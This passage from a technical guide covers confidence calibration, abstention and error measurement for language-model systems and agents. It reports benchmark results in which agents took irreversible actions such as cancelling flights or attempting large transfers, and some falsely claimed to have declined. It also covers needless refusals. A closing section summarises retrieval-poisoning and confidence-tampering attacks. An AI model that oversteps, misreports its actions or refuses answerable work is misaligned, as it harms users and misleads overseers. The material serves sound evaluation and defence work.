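|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (contest maths), running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback, which is definite from code but noisy and ambiguous from search. A crash clearly signals trouble, whereas a search nearly always returns something. But they tested search only on factual questions and code only on maths, with one small model, so the type of question may account for part of the contrast. Training with a reward for accurate confidence, similar to the one Damani and colleagues used, cut the search agents' calibration error by up to 68%.

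Irrelevant search results can instead make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Qwen-2.5-7B without documents refused none of the questions it could answer correctly. Given ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them. When one of the ten passages was relevant, the rate fell back to zero. R-Tuning increased needless refusals to 67.8%.

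The paper's remedy is to measure uncertainty twice, with and without the documents. If uncertainty is low without them, the program uses the model's own answer and ignores the documents. It may refuse only when the two measurements suggest that neither the model nor the documents contain the answer. With ten irrelevant documents, needless refusals fell to 28%, compared with 77% under a simple confidence threshold.

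Reusing a threshold after adding search is risky. A developer should recalibrate on answers the model gave after searching, and check each subject separately. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, found that search helped in economics and sports but often made no difference or made forecasts worse in politics and in science and technology. The study suggests setting budgets and stopping rules for searches, then recalibrating.

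Searching only when confidence is low saves money, but it relies on the confidence score. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) tested retrieval that starts when a model's output expresses uncertainty. The study left out Vicuna because its output expressed uncertainty so rarely that it would hardly ever have triggered a search.

### Fifty steps instead of one answer

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser or a booking system, often over dozens of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a monitor mistakenly stops the agent on 2% of correct steps, it interrupts about 64% of error-free 50-step runs at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

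For 95% of 50-step runs to succeed, the error rate per step has to be about 0.1% or lower. Confirming that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 steps without an error.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Agents sometimes notice a failed step and try again, which helps. But errors can also cause more errors. Fan and colleagues found more hallucinations later in conversations, as models built on their earlier mistakes. An agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so its steps don't meet conformal prediction's requirement that samples be interchangeable. A threshold that guarantees an error rate for separate questions therefore doesn't guarantee it for a run.

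### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system in which a language model plans for a robot and the robot asks a person when the next step is uncertain. Suppose the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes up to four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". Each option has a letter, so the model's choice between letters gives each option a single token probability. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of options. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

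For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They score each calibration example by the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 give a score of 0.4. The program sets a cut-off that enough sequences meet, and applies it at every step of a new task. A sequence meets the cut-off exactly when all its correct options do, so the guarantee covers the whole task. If each step's set instead included the right option 95% of the time, independently, all the sets in a 50-step task would include it in only 8% of runs. With sequence-level calibration, long tasks need larger sets and more questions, because the lowest of many probabilities tends to be low.

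The table shows two experiments with real robots. A "successful plan" means that the robot chose correctly, and a "finished task" means that it also completed the physical work.

| Task and method | Target | Successful plans | Finished tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
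| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its targets for plans, but it asked for help in 92% of the sorting trials. At L = 1, the better results justify asking this often if the burden of helping in an interrupted trial is less than about 0.78 of the value of a finished task. A simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total, needed help in every trial to match KnowNo's success rate.

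The guarantee doesn't depend on a good model. GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain letters, but in an offline test of the kitchen tasks KnowNo still produced successful plans 87% of the time with it, by asking for help 86% of the time. But the guarantee requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks and the person to always choose correctly. It also doesn't cover dropped objects and other physical failures, which is why only 76% of the kitchen tasks were finished.

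### AgentAbstain

A program decided when KnowNo's robots should ask. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents stop when the decision is left to the model. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a sound task and a copy with one change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. The agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and declines or asks about the altered one. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and acting at random scores at most 25%.

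A program checks the log of tool calls for actions that change something, and a language model judges the final message. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average across the 17 models tested was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have stopped.

The tie at the top hides a real difference. Gemini passed 90.5% of the first kind of task and 65.4% of the second, while Claude passed 76.5% and 79.0%. If the two kinds are equally common, Claude gives up about 14 completed tasks for 14 fewer failures to stop, so it is the better choice when L is above roughly 1. If only one task in ten calls for stopping, L has to be above 9. (This treats every failed stop as harmful, which overstates the harm.)

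Across all models, the tasks that called for stopping ended as follows.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped and said so | 59.9% |
| It didn't carry out the action, but never told the user | 17.8% |
| It carried on | 19.7% |
| It acted, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last group is the smallest and the most worrying. In one task, the user gave contradictory instructions for cancelling and rebooking a flight. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Models were no more likely to stop when a task involved changing something than when the user only asked for information.

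More information wouldn't have prevented most of these failures. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output. The benchmark ran each task only once per model. Language models wrote the tasks, though three human annotators each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed.

These results support putting the check in software, just before any action that can't be undone. Liu and colleagues discuss one such proposal, by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks the authority. A blocked call then leads to a clarifying question, a limited check or a handover to a person.

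Such a checkpoint can use a different threshold for each action. A wasted file search might have an L of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 9%, while a wrong payment might have an L of 50, which gives 98%. The order of steps also matters, because an agent that looks for a new seat before cancelling the old one avoids the worst case. Checking fewer steps also reduces false alarms. If only five of the 50 steps are irreversible, a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate that checks only those five interrupts about 10% of error-free runs, compared with 64% if it checks all 50.

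## Testing whether the system abstains well

A developer should test the complete system, including its prompt, search tools and threshold, on questions that played no part in training it or setting the threshold. The test has five steps:

1. Collect questions that have known answers and questions that have none.
2. Run the system on all of them, and save each reply with its confidence score.
3. After each abstention, make the model give its best guess.
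4. Grade every reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or abstained.
5. Plot the selective error rate against coverage.

### Choosing the questions

The test needs unanswerable questions to measure whether the system detects false premises and missing details, and answerable ones so that a system that always abstains doesn't get full marks.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) introduces a set of 3,000 questions that a model has little chance of answering. Its four equal groups cover things that don't exist, events after the model's training data ends, true but very obscure facts, and documents that leave out the value the question asks for. A developer can write questions of each kind for their own subject. If the system can search the web, some of the questions about recent events and obscure facts become answerable, and the answer key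 has to reflect that.

A set like this isn't enough on its own. Şenol and colleagues score models on the share of replies that abstain or hedge, so a model loses points by answering an obscure question correctly. They also calculate 1 minus the share of unhedged wrong answers. A model that always abstains gets a perfect 1 on both scores. A third score measures the calibration of the answers a model does give. Across 14 models, it didn't reliably rise or fall with the other two, so a cautious model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

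The share of unanswerable questions in the test also affects the selective error rate. Suppose a system gets 200 of 300 answerable questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on the other 60. It also answers 30 of 100 unanswerable questions, all wrongly. Its selective error rate is 70/270, or 26%. If only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, the rate in use will be about 18%. The developer should therefore report results for the two groups separately, then weight them by how often users ask each kind of question.

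Ambiguous questions can penalize a system for hesitating when it is right to do so. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised the unclear ones, and discarded those it couldn't fix. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case from 2020.

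### Grading the replies

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the four grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, that counts as an abstention. For an unanswerable question, the correct reply is to abstain or to point out the problem, and any ordinary answer is wrong.

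The developer has to decide in advance how to treat partly correct answers. In AA-Omniscience they score zero, the same as an abstention, so a model can avoid the penalty for an error by giving a vague answer. Some users would find a partial answer such as "25" good enough and others couldn't use it, so reporting these answers separately is safest.

The best guesses from step 3 let you measure over-abstention, which you can't do from the four grades alone. Suppose two systems each abstain on 40 of 100 answerable questions. If the first system's best guesses are right for 4 of those 40 and the second's for 24, the second is withholding many more correct answers, but both can have the same grades.

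Most developers use a program for grading, and its mistakes can be as large as the error rate they want to measure. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If the grader marks 4% of the right answers as wrong and 10% of the wrong answers as right, it reports 38 + 45 = 83 errors, or 8.3% instead of 5%. A developer who grades a sample by hand can estimate both kinds of mistake and correct for them:

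true error rate = (measured rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of right answers the grader rejects, and m is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, this gives (0.083 − 0.04)/0.86, or 5%.

A grader can also favour answers of a certain length. A common word-overlap score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Alexander Fleming", then "It was Alexander Fleming" scores 0.67. "Penicillin was discovered in 1928 by the Scottish bacteriologist Alexander Fleming" scores only 0.31, so a grader with a cut-off of 0.5 would mark it wrong.

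This bias can make a poor confidence score look good. The summed log-probability also falls as answers get longer, so it would seem to predict errors because both the score and the grader's judgments depend partly on length. Checking short and long answers separately by hand would reveal the problem.

### Reading the curve

To draw the curve, the developer sorts the answers by confidence and calculates the selective error rate for the most confident 10% of them, the most confident 20% and so on. In this invented example, two systems each answer ten questions and get three wrong. System X's errors are its most confident answer and its two least confident ones. System Y's errors are its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident answers.

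| Coverage | Selective error rate, X | Selective error rate, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 80% | 13% | 38% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve summarizes such a table in one number, the accuracy of the answers kept, averaged over all cut-offs. Here it is 0.68 for X and 0.80 for Y. Y has the larger area because the most confident answers count at every cut-off, and Y's are more often right. But X is the better choice for a developer who needs 80% coverage, because at that level it gives one wrong answer and Y gives three.

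The choice between X and Y also depends on the error penalty L. At L = 1, X scores best at 80% coverage, with 7 − 1 = 6 points, and Y scores best at 40%, with 4 points. They tie at 4 points when L = 3, and Y is better when L is higher.

### What the summary measures leave out

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones |
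| Brier score | The squared error of the confidence | Whether a good result comes from accurate answers or from informative confidence |
| Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | How well the score orders the answers, combined with accuracy | The confidence values themselves, and the coverage the product needs |
| Net score at a penalty | Right answers minus L times wrong ones | Results at any other penalty |
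| BAS | The average score over all thresholds | Which thresholds matter to the product |

BAS is the newest of these. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, derive it from the decision rule, using the matching penalty L = t/(1 − t) at each threshold t. A program that follows the stated confidence s gives the answer at every threshold up to s and abstains above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the answer therefore earns

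- s if it is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer with 50% confidence scores −0.19. At 90% it scores −1.4, at 99% −3.6 and at 99.9% −5.9. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score is

s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

which is highest when s = p, so a model does best by stating its true confidence. The logarithmic score mentioned earlier also has this property, but it punishes extreme underconfidence as severely as overconfidence. Under BAS, a right answer with 1% confidence still earns 0.01.

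Unlike the squared reward that Damani and colleagues used, BAS does not scale down the penalties, so a few very confident errors can dominate the result. The next table compares two invented systems that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. System P states 90% confidence every time. System Q states 99.9% on ten answers, all wrong, and 88.9% on the other 90, of which 80 are right.

| Measure | P | Q |
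|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 10% | 10% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Net score at L = 3 | 20 | 20 |

Both systems have the same calibration error, and their Brier scores are nearly equal. BAS separates them because Q would still give ten wrong answers in a product that required 99% confidence. But if the product's threshold is 75%, both systems answer everything and do equally well. Wu and colleagues account for this with a version of BAS that gives more weight to the thresholds a product will use.

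The twelve models tested included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3. On SimpleQA, every model had a negative BAS, which is worse than the score of zero a model would get by always stating 0% confidence. Calibration errors on SimpleQA ranged from 49% to 84%. On contest maths, GPT-4o had 11.7% accuracy and a BAS of −5.06, about what it would have scored by stating 99.9% confidence for every answer.

A wrong answer with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so testers have to cap confidence just below 100%. Lowering the cap from 99.9% to 99% reduces the penalty for such an answer from 5.9 to 3.6, which makes a large difference for models that often state 100%. Anyone publishing a BAS should therefore report the cap they used.

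### AA-Omniscience and current models

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The models have no search tools. In the original test, a prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained replies, the three main measures are

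- net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score uses L = 1. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, so it isn't the chance that an answer is wrong.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means that about 12 replies per 100 were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong replies among the 21 per 100 that weren't correct, was therefore about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that at the high setting, Carbon had 58% accuracy, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%.

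The table compares four models' results per 100 questions. The published figures are rounded, so the numbers calculated from them are approximate. "Neither" includes partly correct answers as well as abstentions.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 1 | At L = 3 | At L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
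| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Choosing Carbon over Fable avoids about 7.4 errors and loses 21 correct answers, so Carbon is better when L is above 21/7.4, or about 2.8. Rounding could put this cutoff anywhere between 2.4 and 3.3. An L of 2.8 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 74%. If each reply without a full answer carries a penalty of 0.3, Carbon is better only when L is above about 4.0. At L = 9, Fable would do worse than a system that never answers, unless the developer adds a threshold that withholds its doubtful answers.

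All the figures should come from the same setting. Combining the medium setting's 4% hallucination rate with the high setting's 58% accuracy, for example, would give 1.7 errors for Carbon and a switching point of about 2.0.

Fable's hallucination rate is five times Carbon's, but it makes only about 2.6 times as many errors per question. Among the answers given, excluding partly correct ones, about 13% of Fable's and 7% of Carbon's are wrong, a ratio of less than two.

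The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 28. Its rate is 12/40, or 30%. If it then learns the answers to 19 of those 28 questions and makes no new errors, its rate rises to 12/21, or 57%.

A model with a low rate can still be wrong more often than right. When the test came out in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but it answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

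A system that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it 4th among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. Every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions, so none of them earned its place in the ranking at the time by never answering.

The company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a leading scoreboard now penalizes guessing. But a system that never answers would score 5 of the 15 points, while one that answers everything and gets 45% right would score only 4.5.

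### Comparing versions and small differences

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, called v1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had published. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the grading model. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

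Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored 2 points lower on average on the new set, but that the median drop was only 0.6. Some models must therefore have fallen much more than others, so you can't convert an old score to a new one just by subtracting 2 points. The change is still too small to explain the gap between the original paper's best score, 4.8, and Fable's 67.

Small gaps within one version may also be due to chance. The choice of questions alone gives a net score of 67 a 95% margin of error of about ±2.4 points with 3,000 questions, and about ±7.7 with 300. A developer can detect smaller differences between two systems by giving them the same questions and looking only at those on which their grades differ.

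Results on a hard benchmark don't predict how often a product will be wrong. The original question-writing program kept only questions that leading models found difficult, so users with easier questions should see fewer errors. Results also vary by subject. In 2025, models from three companies took the top places across the six domains, so the overall winner wasn't the best choice for every domain.

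### Asking the same question again

AA-Omniscience runs each question once. One run per question is enough for an average over thousands of questions, but a user who asks the same question again may get a different answer.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

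Some chatbots also presented outdated figures as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. The study used only 22 questions, too few to establish an error rate. But it shows that testing on a single day can miss errors, and that developers need to update the answer key when a law or figure changes.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested consistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind team wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related tasks and ran 18 models on them repeatedly. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when each had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot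 at over 92 percent*, attributes the best result, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The prompts are also harder for models than a random selection of easy tasks, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is weaker evidence about text-only systems.

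A system that abstains on a question once may answer it the next time. Suppose it abstains 80% of the time and gives a wrong answer the other 20%. Someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting the wrong answer at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). People who want an answer retry, so a test that asks each question once underestimates how often they will get an error. The developer can prevent these extra errors by saving the decision to abstain and applying it when the question is repeated.

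Another check is to reword or reorder the options. One such test, AA-Symmetry by Artificial Analysis, does this and also negates the question to see whether a model's decision holds.

### Figures to report

A credible report on a system that can abstain should give these figures:

- the number of answerable and unanswerable questions, with the version and date of the set
- the exact model, reasoning setting, prompt, tools and threshold
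- the number of correct, partly correct, wrong and abstained replies for each kind of question
- the share of withheld answers that would have been right
- the coverage and selective error rate at the chosen threshold, with a 95% upper limit on the error rate
- the score at the product's own penalties for errors and refusals, next to the scores for always answering and never answering
- the grader's error rates on a hand-checked sample of short and long answers
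- the share of questions on which the reply changed when the tester asked again

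## Keeping the error rate when questions change or someone interferes

A threshold limits the error rate only while new questions resemble the calibration set and the system stays the same. These conditions rarely last in a product, because new users ask about new subjects, the developer rewrites the prompt, and the supplier replaces the model with a newer version.

A change in the mix of questions alone can raise the error rate. In an invented example, a system answers 80% of easy questions and gets 1% of those answers wrong. It answers 40% of hard questions and gets 10% of those answers wrong. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 50% and nothing else changes, the error rate among its answers rises from 2% to 4%.

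| 5,000 questions | Easy: answered (wrong) | Hard: answered (wrong) | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month: 4,000 easy, 1,000 hard | 3,200 (32) | 400 (40) | 72% | 2% |
| This month: 2,500 easy, 2,500 hard | 2,000 (20) | 1,000 (100) | 60% | 4% |

The selective error rate doubles at the same threshold, although the system is as good as before on each kind of question. Coverage also falls, which the developer can see without grading any answers. This drop is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether errors have risen.

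### Measured losses

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of change with school science questions. They set a threshold to keep errors under 10% on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the hard share to half. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix didn't change. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level cut that share of trials to zero. Part of the effect came from defining "hard" by the model's own confidence. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of trials with one threshold and 2% with three.

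Asking the same model to reason before answering did more damage.

| Prompt and threshold | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 87% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning prompt, old threshold | 67% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning prompt, new threshold | 36% | 6.7% |

Per 100 questions, the new threshold avoids about 11 errors but loses about 20 correct answers, so it is worth using if the error penalty L is above 1.8. Some rewordings have less effect. For example, a prompt in formal academic language left the error rate at 7.8%.

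New subjects can make both calibration and ranking much worse. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options. Qwen3-4B's calibration error was 8% on familiar tasks and 40% when it sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Fine-tuning on other tasks, followed by temperature scaling, reduced the 40% to 13%. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, even the most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30 to 60% of the time on the bank messages and on a set of financial news, so no confidence threshold would make its answers reliable on those two tasks.

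Changing the language does less harm, at least in one comparison. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated on some groups of languages and tested on others, and the calibration error was 14% for token probabilities and 8% for the paper's own method.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, old calibration questions can stand in for new ones. Suppose the calibration set has 800 easy and 200 hard questions, and users now ask equal numbers of each. Each hard question then counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each easy one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times when the developer chooses the threshold. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective number of questions is

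(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is 640 here instead of 1,000.

Real questions aren't labelled "easy" or "hard". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, train a classifier to tell new questions from calibration questions by their embeddings. If the classifier gives a calibration question a probability p of being new, that question's weight is p/(1 − p), multiplied by a constant that corrects for the sizes of the two groups. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers.

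In tests of 16 older open models on 272 pairs of subjects, with calibration on one subject and testing on the other, ordinary conformal prediction often fell short of its 90% coverage target. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model, mostly by correcting the worst cases, and made the prediction sets modestly larger.

Reweighting assumes that the system is still as accurate as before on each kind of question. It can't compensate for a subject missing from the calibration set, or for a new model. Guarantees are also much harder to get when the weights have to be estimated. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage in 1,024 simulated settings. They succeeded in 583 when they knew the exact weights, but in only 8 when they had to estimate them. When they tested a real change, from questions about encyclopedia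 articles to questions about news stories, their method gave no guarantee.

A cruder precaution is to calibrate on two dissimilar sets of questions and always use the stricter of the two thresholds. When Saeed and colleagues did this with a 10% target, the error rate was too high in 3 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 2 of 27 for the larger. Their main method, which used the stricter threshold only for unfamiliar inputs, failed in 4 tests for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Always using the stricter threshold reduced the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. They found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs a new test.

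### Updating the threshold from feedback

A system that learns which of its answers were wrong can adjust its own threshold after each one:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (e − α)

Here e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, α is the target error rate, and γ sets the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.95 percentage points and a right answer lowers it by 0.05 points.

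Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that a rule of this type cut violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the questions changed gradually. When they came from an entirely different dataset, the fixed threshold and all seven step sizes missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would lower the threshold after an error. If the code does the same, these results are a poor test of the method.)

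Sometimes no threshold can meet the target without many refusals. If a model would get a share μ of the new questions wrong, and μ is above the target α, the system has to refuse at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, even with a perfect confidence score. With 24% wrong and a target of 10%, that is 16% of all questions. A small graded sample gives a rough value for μ, so a developer can check whether the target is realistic before adjusting anything.

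Feedback is also incomplete. If users notice and report only 80% of errors, a reported rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%. The system gets no feedback on questions it refused, so a threshold that has risen too far may never come down.

### Auditing a random sample

Developers can monitor the error rate by grading a random sample of answers instead of relying on users' reports. Suppose the selective error rate is normally 2% and a developer wants to detect a rise to 4%. Grading 425 answers, with an alarm at 14 or more errors, catches the rise 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Grading 50 answers, with an alarm at four or more errors, catches it only 14% of the time. At three minutes per answer, grading 425 answers takes about 21 hours.

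At a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer who runs this audit every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it is sensible to check a second sample before changing the threshold.

The audit should include refused questions, with the model made to give its best guess, because a threshold carried over from other questions can be far too strict. Salem and colleagues applied a threshold they had set for Llama-3.1-8B on a hard exam to the science questions. The model answered 29% of them, compared with 70% when they set the threshold on science questions. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the exam threshold blocked every answer.

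Automatic monitors are cheaper but detect only certain changes. Saeed and colleagues tested them on streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 from a changed source. Monitors that tracked the estimated risk of error, or how far each question was from familiar ones, detected new subjects in at least 97% of streams, usually within about a dozen questions. They missed nearly every case in which the only change was how often each option was correct. Counting how often the model chose each option detected 95 to 99% of those cases, but this method works only with a fixed list of options, and it gave false alarms in 6 to 10% of unchanged streams.

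An alarm doesn't lower the error rate by itself. In the same study, the system switched to a stricter threshold after each alarm. On general exam questions, the share of streams with more than 10% errors then fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

### Recalibrating at every model update

An update can make a threshold unreliable with little change in accuracy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on one task after another. In the worst case, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Fine-tuning had changed the model's probabilities much more than it changed which answer ranked first.

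On the most varied sequence of tasks tested, prediction-set coverage fell by 33 points with the old thresholds. Choosing a new threshold for each task, using 200 questions kept out of training, cut the loss to 1.8 points. With a single new threshold for all tasks, coverage still fell by 5.6 points.

The same remedy works for a new subject if there are enough graded questions. With a target error rate of 10%, Salem and colleagues could not set any threshold for Llama-3.1-8B from 25 science questions, because 25 are too few even if the model answers them all correctly. Coverage was 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

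When a supplier replaces a commercial model, the developer can't see what changed inside it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed audit set and rerunning it after any change of provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings, then pausing or going back if reliability drops. *RADE* (2026) suggests first counting how many requests in such a set now get a different outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer. If 60 of 1,000 outcomes differ, those 60 need inspection. This count misses answers that were right and are now wrong, so the developer must grade the answers as well. Confidence scores can't reliably replace this grading, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal for predicting which answers an update will make worse.

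Anyone who uses a second model to score answers has to test its updates too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Relabelling can correct leniency, but it can't recover a ranking from identical scores. They propose an audit of about 200 calls to find out which problem a new version has before anyone relies on it. They studied scores for the quality of proposals, so whether scores for factual answers fail in the same way is still untested.

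### When somebody interferes on purpose

The guarantees behind a threshold depend on questions arriving more or less at random. An attacker can look for questions that the system gets confidently wrong and ask only those, so a 2% average error rate offers no protection. Random audits don't help much either. If an attack affects one answer in 2,000, a sample of 425 answers has only a 19% chance of including an affected one.

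Someone who tampers with a model can also change its confidence without changing its answers, as Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 on multiple-choice questions, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the tampering. If it takes effect only on particular inputs, recalibrating on ordinary questions won't reveal it either. Inflated confidence lets errors through the threshold, and lowered confidence makes the system refuse questions it could answer.

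Systems that search for documents can also be attacked through those documents, since other people may write them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a collection of millions and got the system to give a false answer of their choice about 90% of the time. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) that a single planted document can make a system refuse a particular question. The refusal appears to result from missing information or a safety concern, so a developer who counts refusals might mistake it for ordinary caution.

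These experiments used older models, but newer ones also depend heavily on what they retrieve. In tests by Xie and colleagues, models seldom abstained on unanswerable questions when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, although nobody had planted that evidence to deceive them.

Most confidence scores offer little protection against a falsehood planted in a document the model relies on. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. If the program samples ten answers that all rely on that document, they will probably agree, so semantic entropy will be low. A self-check that rereads the document is likely to approve the answer too.

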